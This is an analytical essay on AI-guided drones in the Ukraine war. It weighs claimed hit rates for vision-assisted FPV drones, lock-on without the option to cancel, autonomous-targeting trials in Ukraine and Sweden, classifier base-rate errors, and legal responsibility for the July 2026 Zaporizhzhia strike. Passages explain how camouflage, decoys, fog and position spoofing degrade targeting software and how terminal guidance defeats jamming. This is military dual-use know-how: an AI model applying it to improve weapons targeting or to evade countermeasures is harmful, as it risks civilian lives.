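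The 70 to 80 per cent figure for computer vision deserves the most suspicion because it is so widely repeated. CSIS reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on it, but does not say how many flights it is based on. Some of those companies sell the modules. Litnarovych, writing for the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that The Fourth Law's chief executive separately claimed a two- to fourfold gain.

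The starting point is also doubtful. CSIS reports that accuracy rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, whereas Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The lower baseline resembles the rate for typical missions in CSIS's own interviews, and the higher one matches the rate for skilled pilots. If good crews got the modules first, which would be natural for scarce equipment, the fair comparison is with skilled pilots, and accuracy roughly doubled. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, but its figures give a range of three and a half to eight times.

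Pilots also choose when to lock on, and they will tend to do it when the light is good and the target stands out. If the link fails before the drone gets close enough to lock on, a unit might record the attempt as a failed vision-assisted attack or an ordinary loss to jamming, or not record it at all.

The two actual counts are small, but they suggest how far trials differ from combat. If the true hit rate were 50 per cent, ten hits in ten launches would happen about once in 1,000 tries, so the trial was almost certainly easier than the combat the Nemesis brigade faced. If the true rate in combat were 75 per cent, ten or fewer hits in twenty would happen about once in 70 tries. The brigade was new to the equipment, and its crews may have improved since. Still, the only combat count of vision-assisted strikes in the table is well below the headline figure.

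### Figures from 2026

The 2026 evidence is much better on scale than on accuracy. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reported in September that in three months Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range above 200 kilometres, and that most had AI guidance. The website Trench Art argued in July that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. The claim is plausible, since an army at war would be unlikely to buy so many modules if they did nothing, but Trench Art gave no hit rate to support it.

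Ukraine's totals don't show whether vision guidance has raised the hit rate of FPV drones. The Unmanned Systems Forces flew 832,000 sorties in their first seven months and hit 168,000 targets, a rate of 20 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit*. By early June 2026 the totals had reached 1.65 million sorties and 350,000 targets, which means that about 22 per cent of the later sorties produced a hit. But the totals cover everything the force flies, and its targets range from soldiers to reconnaissance aircraft, so the FPV hit rate could have risen a great deal without moving the average much.

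Crews have more incentive to record hits than misses, because units earn equipment points for every verified strike, much as they do for ground-robot missions, while documenting a miss gains a crew nothing. The demand for proof should make false claims harder. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* gives the total number of targets struck in part of 2026.

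The highest 2026 figure is for interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft rather than targets on the ground. With AI assistance, they succeed up to 95 per cent of the time, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. An aircraft against open sky is usually easier to follow than a soldier in a line of trees.

### The success chain

A worked example shows why fixing the radio link helps so much and still leaves many failures. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a drone has a 0.8 chance of reaching the target area. If it gets there, the link holds with a chance of 0.5. If the link holds, the drone hits with a chance of 0.7, and if it hits, the warhead explodes with a chance of 0.9. The chance that all four steps work is

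0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent.

Terminal guidance mainly improves the second step, because the attack no longer needs the link at the end. Raising that figure to 0.9 gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.454, or about 45 per cent.

The success rate nearly doubles, but more than half the drones still fail. A perfect link would raise the rate only to 50 per cent. Even if the software also hit the target every time, the rate would be 65 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9). To reach 70 or 80 per cent, more drones have to arrive and more warheads have to explode, and a camera module doesn't help with either.

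A reported success rate can also reach 70 per cent if counting starts later in the flight. In the first version of the example, 70 per cent of the drones that arrive with a working link hit their targets, but only 25 per cent of all drones launched arrive, hit and explode. A company that counts from lock-on and a brigade that counts from launch could therefore publish figures almost three times apart, even if both report honestly.

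Jajcay's count allows a similar calculation with real losses. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent. If those 37 in every 100 sorties had succeeded as often as the other 63, the overall success rate would have risen from 43 per cent to 68 per cent (43 ÷ 63). A success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable for a good crew with easy targets, but harder to believe as an average across an army.

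The assumption that drones saved from jamming by terminal guidance hit as often as the rest is optimistic. Jammers protect valuable targets, which are likely to have nets and camouflage too. If terminal guidance gets more drones through to these harder targets, the hit rate may drop. In the worked example, a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the result with terminal guidance from 45 to 39 per cent.

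### Whether the pilot's choice settles the matter

Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. UNITED24 Media reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages, but that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. As reported, the rules cover the choice of target and do not require that anyone be able to cancel the attack afterwards.

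Descriptions of the same drones therefore conflict. CSIS writes of a "human-in-the-loop approach" in which operators can override the software, and elsewhere of a drone that locks on outside jamming range and proceeds "without a human in the loop". Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to moments a few seconds apart. The US directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous throughout, and the Geneva description would not cover it either, at least while it pursues the object the pilot picked.

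There is a good argument that the pilot's choice of target is enough. A mortar crew can't recall a shell either, though it may be in the air for twenty seconds or more, and we judge the crew by what they knew when they fired. At its top speed of 70 miles an hour, an FPV drone covers 500 metres in about 16 seconds, so a pilot who locks on at that distance is in much the same position as the mortar crew, with a better view of the target. If firing the mortar is acceptable, being unable to call off the drone can't by itself make using it unacceptable.

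The comparison weakens as the range grows. By the summer of 2025, NORDA's software could lock on from 2,000 metres. At the same speed, that flight takes over a minute, long enough for a person to walk about 90 metres. A family might come out of a house, or the soldiers might raise their hands. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. With the screen dark, the pilot cannot see such changes, so nobody is in a position to cancel the attack because of them.

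A badly aimed shell lands somewhere around the point the crew chose, so they can keep civilians' houses outside that area, but a tracker that drifts may follow another object altogether. If a pilot chooses an army truck and the software switches to a bus, the pilot's decision to attack the truck doesn't establish who is responsible for deaths on the bus. The pilot might still be to blame for locking on in heavy traffic. So might a commander who knew how often the software drifted, or the officials who approved it without finding out.

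Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. His objection applies more to software that proposes targets than to pixel lock, where the pilot finds the target and has no machine advice to defer to. The difference between the two is shrinking, though. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit described by CSIS, detects possible targets by itself, and its categories include civilian cars as well as tanks.

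Where a drone flies matters as much as its software. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukraine deliberately keeps humans choosing the targets of long-range drones because they spend hours over civilian areas. The same concern applies after lock-on. Sixteen seconds without a way to cancel the attack is a small risk over an empty field at the front, but a minute over a market town is a serious one. The pilot of a cable drone can still turn it away, so a commander who sends a vision-assisted drone among civilians when a cable drone could do the job has chosen to give up that ability.

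## Two trials of drones that pick their own targets

A vision-assisted FPV drone follows an object that a pilot has marked, but in two trials the software chose the object. In about 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked whatever they found in an area near the front, with no link to their crew and no video. In January 2026, a Swedish drone on a test range ranked several objects and bombed the one with the highest score, within boundaries that people had drawn on a map. Both trials reportedly ended in a hit, but nobody appears to have published how often either system picks the wrong object.

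### The Ukrainian test

The public account of this test comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He described it to New Scientist, which published Matthew Sparkes's report on 10 June 2026, two years after the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. A later analysis, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. It reports that the drones had a "Terminator mode" in which they cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without further human input.

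The Ukrainians had no video to watch, so they flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found the dead. This shows that soldiers died there, but not what the software had taken them for, or whether they were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when they were hit. Because the area was so heavily contested, it may not even rule out that a shell or an ordinary drone killed them.

Two deaths from ten drones don't give a success rate either, because one drone could have killed both men while the other nine hit vehicles, tree stumps or nothing.

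Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal points out that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that makes such drones, so he may gain from the claim, although it contradicts his government's stated position. The claim is technically plausible. Software that could find people and vehicles in a picture was already common in 2024, and a drone ordered to destroy everything doesn't have to tell targets apart from everything else, which is the hardest part of the job.

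*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's short notice of the New Scientist article, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, the people who chose the area did most of the target selection, because they treated everything inside it as a target. Errors are hard to define under such an order, because it covers medics and farmers as much as riflemen.

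### The Swedish trial

Scaleout, a Swedish software company, tested its drone in the snow in Karlskoga at −18 °C. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026), which retells a TechRadar article, the drone found several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026), explains how the software chooses a target. The software detects and labels objects in the camera image, then estimates where each one is. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from the object's apparent size and the actual size of that type of object. It then uses a formula to score and rank the detections, based on criteria that people set before the mission. The drone approaches the highest-scoring object. If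 it loses sight of the target, it flies to the target's last known position and looks again.

The ranking changes as new detections arrive, so a drone flying towards one vehicle can turn towards another that scores higher without human approval. People decided in advance what makes a target valuable, but not which vehicle the drone would hit. The drone therefore seems to fit the working description that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026.

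Press reports disagree about how much the drone did alone. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, credits it with "no human input and zero external comms". Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that it relied on a map drawn by humans. According to InternetUA, people also set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never had to step in. These accounts are consistent if the software did not use the link and the pilot kept it for emergencies. In that case, a human was on the loop throughout. The trial showed that the software could finish the task without help, but the range crew never had to deal with a drone that was going wrong and could not be stopped.

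The phrase "NATO-backed" could also mislead. NATO's innovation accelerator selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project called Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). Support for a reconnaissance project does not mean NATO tested or approved a drone that chooses what to bomb.

There is little evidence for the hit, even though it happened on a test range with people present. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors issued a press release about the three-day event, which involved about 20 startups and technology companies, but according to InternetUA the release did not mention the hit. Scaleout describes a strike demonstration and reports stable pursuit of a target, but does not say how many attempts were made.

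Scaleout's account also differs from the press reports on the aircraft and its targets. InternetUA identifies the drone as BAE's ALMA, a loitering munition that Bofors presented as a concept in January and is developing with several startups, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up*. Scaleout names a different aircraft and lists three types of target: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The armoured engineering vehicle in the press reports is none of these. Scaleout may have flown more than once, or the engineering vehicle may have stood in for a launcher. Otherwise, the software gave its top score to a vehicle outside its own categories, which would make the hit an error.

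Scaleout did measure how accurately the drone located its targets. Estimates from single frames were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, but combining many frames brought the error down to 1 to 2 metres. This is impressive for a single camera in winter. But these figures only measure how well the drone located an object, and a drone can locate a vehicle to within a metre and still hit the wrong one because it misidentified its target.

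One hit is very weak evidence of a drone's success rate. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it rules out only rates below 5 per cent, because a drone that picked correctly 5 times in 100 could still succeed on its first attempt with that probability.

The Swedish system would at least leave investigators more evidence than the Ukrainian one. The drone stores each detection with its label, confidence score and time, and sends the record to the ground station whenever a radio link is available. If the drone is lost before the link returns, any records it has not sent are lost too.

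### How a classifier decides

The software that labels objects is a classifier, a program that assigns all or part of an image to a category. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program so that the correct label gets a higher score.

The finished classifier contains numerical patterns that went with the label "launcher" in the training pictures, not a written definition of a missile launcher that an inspector could read. Some of these patterns may have nothing to do with launchers. If most of the launchers in those pictures stood on snow, a snowy background can raise the launcher score of anything parked there.

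The classifier gives a new picture a score for each category it was trained on. A combine harvester may not belong to any of them. Ideally all its scores would then be low, but it may share enough edges and proportions with a launcher to get a high launcher score.

The confidence threshold is the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising it produces fewer false positives, which are objects the software flags although they are not valid targets, but more false negatives, which are valid targets it fails to flag.

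No threshold is right for every mission, because the two errors harm different people. After a false negative, the attacker loses an opportunity to strike, and the missed launcher may later kill the attacker's soldiers. A false positive may kill a bystander. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to weigh these harms, usually long before the flight and without knowing who will be in the area.

Averaging scores over many frames removes random flicker, such as a score that jumps when the camera shakes, but not mistakes with a lasting cause. A harvester that resembles a launcher in one frame will probably resemble it in the next, so a hundred frames may provide little more evidence than one.

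### Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets, and its software flags 95 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of the other objects. On average, it flags 47.5 targets (0.95 × 50) and 99.5 other objects (0.01 × 9,950), so only about a third of its 147 flags are correct.

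The cause is the base rate, the share of all the objects that are valid targets. Here it is 0.5 per cent. There are 199 other objects for every target, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the targets do. If p is the base rate, s the share of targets that the software catches and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

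The following table changes one part of the example at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Targets among objects | Targets caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 of 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Higher threshold | 50 of 10,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Fog, original threshold | 50 of 10,000 | 60% | 1% | 30 | 99.5 | 23% |
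| Boundary that excludes 9,000 harmless objects | 50 of 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |

The effect of a false flag depends on the control architecture. If a person has to approve each attack, they can review the 147 flags and reject the hundred or so that are wrong, provided they have the time and do not simply trust the software. If ten drones attack flagged objects at random without human supervision, they will hit about three valid targets and seven other objects. A drone that attacks the highest-scoring objects first should do better, because correct flags usually score higher than false ones. The size of the improvement depends on the classifier, and the harvester that looks just like a launcher will still score near the top.

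Testing for false positives takes far more work than a demonstration. For 95 per cent of the flags in the original example to be right, the software must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 4,000 harmless objects. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to present it with about 12,000 different harmless objects and see no false flags. A snowfield with several military vehicles cannot provide such a test, because targets are common there and harmless objects are scarce, the reverse of a road through a town.

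Ukraine has since run larger trials. Its Defence Ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, tested drones that detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Six of seven companies' systems passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The entry gives neither the pass mark nor any error rates. A system could pass by hitting every moving target on the range without anyone learning whether it would also strike a moving ambulance. The question now matters beyond testing, because Ukraine has attributed three civilian deaths in July 2026 to a Russian drone with experimental AI targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental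 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

### Fog, camouflage and decoys

CSIS provides the best published indication of how much combat conditions matter. It reports an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, compared with up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. An object at half the distance covers four times as many pixels in the image, so with the same camera, software seems to need about four times as many pixels to recognise a target in combat. CSIS does not separate the causes of the shorter range, which may include weather, camouflage, dust and movement.

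Weather caused trouble in the Swedish trial too. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" in terrain that already offered little contrast, but gives no detection rate with or without fog. Fog makes objects look more like their background, which tends to lower the scores the software gives them. If the threshold stays the same, the software misses more targets and, as in the table's third row, a smaller share of its flags is correct. Lowering the threshold to recover the missed targets also increases false flags.

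Camouflage has a similar effect, but the enemy controls it. It lowers a real target's score below the threshold, causing a false negative. Decoys cause false positives. Suppose an enemy adds 50 decoy launchers to the original example and the software flags 80 per cent of them. That adds 40 false flags and lowers the share of flags that are correct from 32 to 25 per cent. A strike on a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon but harms nobody. If the enemy puts decoys near houses, however, they can draw attacks there, and if no person is watching, the fakes may go unnoticed.

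CSIS writes that software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, while Scaleout warns that camouflage and new types of target will degrade a model's performance over time. They can both be right, because software may pick out a netted tank that a tired soldier would miss, if its training pictures included tanks under that kind of net, and then fail when the enemy changes the net. CSIS adds that the models need a constant supply of new data from the battlefield. Neither gives a success rate against decoys or camouflage, so we can't tell from their accounts how large the software's advantage is or how quickly it shrinks.

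Unfamiliar scenes cause problems even without enemy deception. A classifier trained on vehicles in snow may do worse in a ploughed field or a car park. Scaleout's head, Hellander, told Uppsala University that models have to adapt as threats and landscapes change, or they may be out of date just when soldiers depend on them.

Scaleout's system retrains the model continually. Each ground station trains it on what its own unit has seen, and the company's software combines the changes and sends a new version to every station. One battalion's encounter with a new kind of camouflage can then help all the others, though the first drones to encounter it won't have been trained on it. The system could also spread mistakes. If one unit labels farm lorries as command vehicles, other units' drones may learn to do the same.

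Updates also limit how long a test result remains valid, because the result applies only to the version tested. Small Wars Journal observes that military institutions developed around hardware and never planned for a weapon that gains new capabilities through a software update a week after they acquired it. Investigators of a wrongful strike would need to know which version was on the drone, what data had gone into it and who had approved its release.

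### What a line on a map can fix

Both trials used a geographic limit. Before the flight, people mark out an area, and the software attacks only what it finds inside. The limit does not depend on the classifier, so it works equally well for objects the developers never imagined. As long as the drone locates itself correctly, it will not attack a school ten kilometres outside the area, even if the school's boiler house looks like a radar vehicle.

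The larger benefit is that the boundary raises the base rate of targets. In the table's last row, people have drawn a boundary that excludes 9,000 of the harmless objects and none of the targets. The classifier is no better than before, but 83 per cent of its flags are now right. To achieve the same over the whole area, developers would have to cut the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level, which is much harder than drawing a boundary on a map.

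In a trench system full of soldiers, a drone can select targets almost entirely by the boundary of the area it searches. If 95 of the 100 people in that area are enemy fighters, a drone that attacks everyone it finds will be right 95 per cent of the time with no real classifier. This may be the best defence of the Ukrainian test, but it depends on someone having found out who was in the area. The drone would also attack the other five people, who might be medics, wounded men or residents who refused to leave.

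The boundary also gives investigators a starting point, because a named officer approved a particular area at a particular time. They can ask what she knew about the people in it. Small Wars Journal raises the concern that when software selects the target, blame could fall on the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. A boundary doesn't settle who is to blame, but it does link one decision to a person.

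A boundary on where the drone may attack works only if the drone's position estimates are right. Spoofing can corrupt those estimates, and so can misidentifying an object if the system judges distance by size. If the software takes a 5-metre car for a 10-metre launcher, it will judge the car to be twice as far away as it is. A car 400 metres away, short of the boundary, may then appear to be 800 metres away, inside the area where the drone has permission to attack. The boundary was meant to limit the harm from such mistakes, but in this case it would not protect the car.

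Even a perfectly accurate boundary does not protect civilians inside it. In the example with 1,000 objects, each harmless one still has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. The boundary also reflects what people knew when they drew it, and a family can drive across it an hour later.

Limiting the category of target helps with some of this. The Harpy attacks only radar emitters, which few civilians carry, and Scaleout's three types of vehicle are far easier to distinguish from civilians and civilian objects than "anything in the area" is. But international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take precautions, and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Whether the harm would be excessive depends on who is near the target, which a target category doesn't cover.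 A classifier that detects only launchers gives the same score to a launcher in an empty field and a launcher beside a bus queue.

Surrender is even harder to account for. Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds have left unable to fight, as long as he commits no hostile act. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is still inside the boundary and in the same uniform, so neither the map nor a category such as "soldier" can distinguish him from a lawful target. Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but from a few hundred metres a whole person may cover only a pixel or two, and wounded men often make no gesture. A pilot with a working video link might notice and call off the attack, but the Ukrainian drones had cut their video links before they began to search.

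## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 and who answers for it

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine says the drone carried software that could select a target on its own, like the drones in the two trials. But the drone crashed before it reached its target, whatever that was, so the strike is a poor example of a machine selecting a person to kill.

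### The attack

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres. An operator normally flies it by radio. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers around the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He added that a drone detector "no longer saves you", because these detectors work by picking up radio signals.

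The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, gave the first account on the day of the strike. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* quotes his figures of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. He said the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars, and did not mention a wall or artificial intelligence. The death toll later rose to three when Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

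The claim about the drone's autonomy became public seven weeks later in a New York Times investigation. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that people programmed the drone to fly to that particular station, where its software was to choose the object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, but that it crashed into a wall on the way. The Insider describes the crash as a failure to get around a building near the station. The governor's version is consistent with this if the wall stood on the station's grounds or at their edge.

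When Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared, Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike or explained what the drone was or why it was sent to a petrol station. The Kremlin usually says that Russian forces hit only military sites. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, repeated this after a different attack a year earlier, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Kremlin makes cynical statement after massive strike on Kyiv* (2025).

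### What investigators found and what they inferred

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, including air defence commanders and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons for calling the drones autonomous.

| What Ukrainian investigators report | What it supports | What it leaves open |
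|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It may have flown to stored coordinates without recognising anything |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody steered the others by radio either | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could run vision software in flight | Which software it ran |
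| Stored images of the terrain | It could navigate by comparing them with its camera's view | Whether it also selected targets |
| Readable code that lists types of target, such as propane tanks | Developers had prepared it to choose an object near the end of the flight | Whether it had found one before it hit the wall |

The case that the drone selected its own target depends almost entirely on the code. Everything else in the table is also consistent with a simpler drone that follows landmarks to a fixed point and dives. Outsiders know the code only from officials' descriptions.

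It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Kramer writes that the computer "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted, which suggests it came from the drone that killed the three civilians. That drone exploded, though, and Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. The officials showed reporters the debris of two other drones, which had failed to detonate. The readable computer may have survived the blast, or it may have come from a more intact drone of the same type. In that case, the investigators inferred the fatal drone's software from another drone's. The inference is reasonable, but Russia was still experimenting, and two drones in the same wave could have carried different versions.

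The only confirmation from outside Ukraine's government and its circle of experts came from Nvidia, which looked at the newspaper's photographs and agreed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This confirms what hardware was in the two other drones, but not what the hardware did. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module supports that claim well, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened beside the petrol station.

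Ukraine's account fits what else is known, although Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as frightening. Its investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Beskrestnov also said that Russia had used V2U drones, another AI-guided type, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). The drone used in Zaporizhzhia was probably of a type that can select an object by itself, but it is not known whether it did so on this flight.

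Even if it had, people had already made most of the decisions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubted in an interview that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says that people had chosen the station and the kind of object and decided to launch, and that there was "not an enormous amount of choice going on". Beskrestnov describes a looser use of such drones, in which the crew sets a direction and tells the drone to attack the first warehouse it sees. The software then chooses the site as well, which under the Geneva chair's test would be a much clearer case of autonomous target selection than an attack on a named petrol station.

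Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In the sense used here, the human was out of the loop from launch. But the same is true of a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates, and Russia has killed many people with those. The software's choice of target would be new, but that part of the account has the least evidence.

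### How much of the harm autonomy explains

People chose the petrol station, and software was supposed to choose an object there. The drone failed to fly past a building on the way.

A classification error therefore cannot explain the deaths unless it drew the drone towards the wall. The drone may instead have been slightly off course because its stored images did not match the streets below. It may have correctly recognised a propane tank and steered for it, clipping a building that stood partly in the way. A gust of wind or a broken control surface could also have sent any plywood aircraft into the building. Target selection contributed to the crash only if the software had already picked a target and was flying towards it.

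A piloted drone could also have crashed. Jajcay's FPV team often lost the picture close to the ground. A pilot with a clear picture does not guarantee safety either. Someone was presumably watching through the camera of the fibre-optic drone that hit a petrol station in Kharkiv four days before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The Kharkiv strike injured three people, including a seven-year-old child, according to Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone targets gas station in Kharkiv* (2026).

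UN monitors recorded 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine that month, 111 of them from short-range drones, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). Most short-range drones have pilots. A person in control protects civilians only when trying to avoid harming them, and Russia has a record of attacking petrol stations, so there is little reason to think a pilot would have spared this one.

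If the drone had flown perfectly on 6 July and made a direct hit, it could have killed fewer people than the crash did, or many more. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026) reports that a drone attack in June set tanks of liquefied gas on fire at another Zaporizhzhia station and injured an employee.

Autonomy probably mattered most earlier in the flight. With no radio link to jam or detect, this Molniya was more likely to arrive than a radio-controlled one and gave less warning when it did. An illustration shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 30 of every 100 radio-controlled drones sent at petrol stations get through, compared with 75 of every 100 autonomous ones, and each arrival is equally likely to kill someone. If a is the share of autonomous drones that arrive and r the share of radio-controlled ones, then

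share of deaths due to autonomy = (a − r) ÷ a = (0.75 − 0.30) ÷ 0.75 = 60 per cent.

The software in this example never misidentifies anything, but it causes extra deaths because it delivers more warheads to the places people have chosen.

Russia could get much of the same benefit while keeping a pilot. Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a Molniya guided by fibre-optic cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). If a cable-guided Molniya had hit the same wall of the same station, the three victims would still have died, but no one would be asking whether a machine had killed them.

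### What the law asks of each person and institution

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks of this strike, "Who intended those deaths?" He argues that international criminal law ties guilt to a person's intent, but the operators had selected a category of target, not a specific victim.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, even if nobody intended any deaths. A prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to attack the object and knew the facts that made it civilian. The attack is a crime even if the building is empty. On Ukraine's account, people deliberately sent the drone to this station, so it makes no difference whether the software then chose to hit a tank or a pump.

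Much then depends on whether the station was a civilian object. Under Additional Protocol I, the station was civilian unless it made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. A station that mainly fuels army lorries could meet this test, but an ordinary one serving the public normally would not. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing its autonomous drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres.

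Evidence from the wider campaign could support either side. The governor of Sumy region counted 13 attacks on petrol stations there in June and said they aimed to disrupt logistics and the supply of fuel to communities, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). A Russian defence lawyer would stress "logistics". But to justify this strike, an army would have to explain what this station did for Ukraine's forces, and a general wish to cause fuel shortages would not be enough.

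Intent matters more for other charges. To convict someone of wilful killing, prosecutors would have to show that the accused meant to kill, or knew that deaths would follow "in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 Lubanga case, the court's appeals judges read that phrase as virtual certainty, so knowing that somebody might die is not enough. If the station was a lawful target, the remaining charge would be launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, which is also hard to prove.

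The operator who loaded the mission and launched the drone could be guilty of attacking a civilian object if they knew the station was civilian. Superior orders are no excuse when the order is manifestly unlawful. If officers had described the station as an army fuel depot, the operator might have a defence, since an honest mistake about the facts can remove the intent. Nobody has publicly named the operator.

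A commander who ordered the attack is in the same legal position as the operator, and probably knew more. Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians. Because they had no link to the drone, the attackers had to do all of this before launch. They could have looked at the station beforehand. They could also have attacked at an hour when few customers were likely to be there, but they attacked in the afternoon.

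Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war but is not by itself a crime under the Rome Statute. It can help prove one, because a commander who never checked will struggle to claim an honest mistake. Commanders also answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent and would be easy to meet after weeks of strikes on petrol stations. The 50th Varyag brigade was the main operator of the autonomous Molniya, according to preliminary Ukrainian assessments reported by Euromaidan Press, but investigators would still have to connect the brigade to this flight.

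The International Criminal Court has already used this approach. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, without needing to know who had programmed each missile. The charges included directing attacks at civilian objects.

A developer prepared the software to look for propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone had trained "in virtual reality to track specific objects". Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a war crime is guilty if they meant to make the crime easier, and a person who contributes to a group's crime can be guilty if they knew what the group intended. A developer who built a general recogniser for military lorries would be hard to convict on either ground. Choosing propane tanks is stronger evidence of intent or knowledge because they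 are common at petrol stations, but armies store gas too. Prosecutors would want the developers' messages or the order for the tests.

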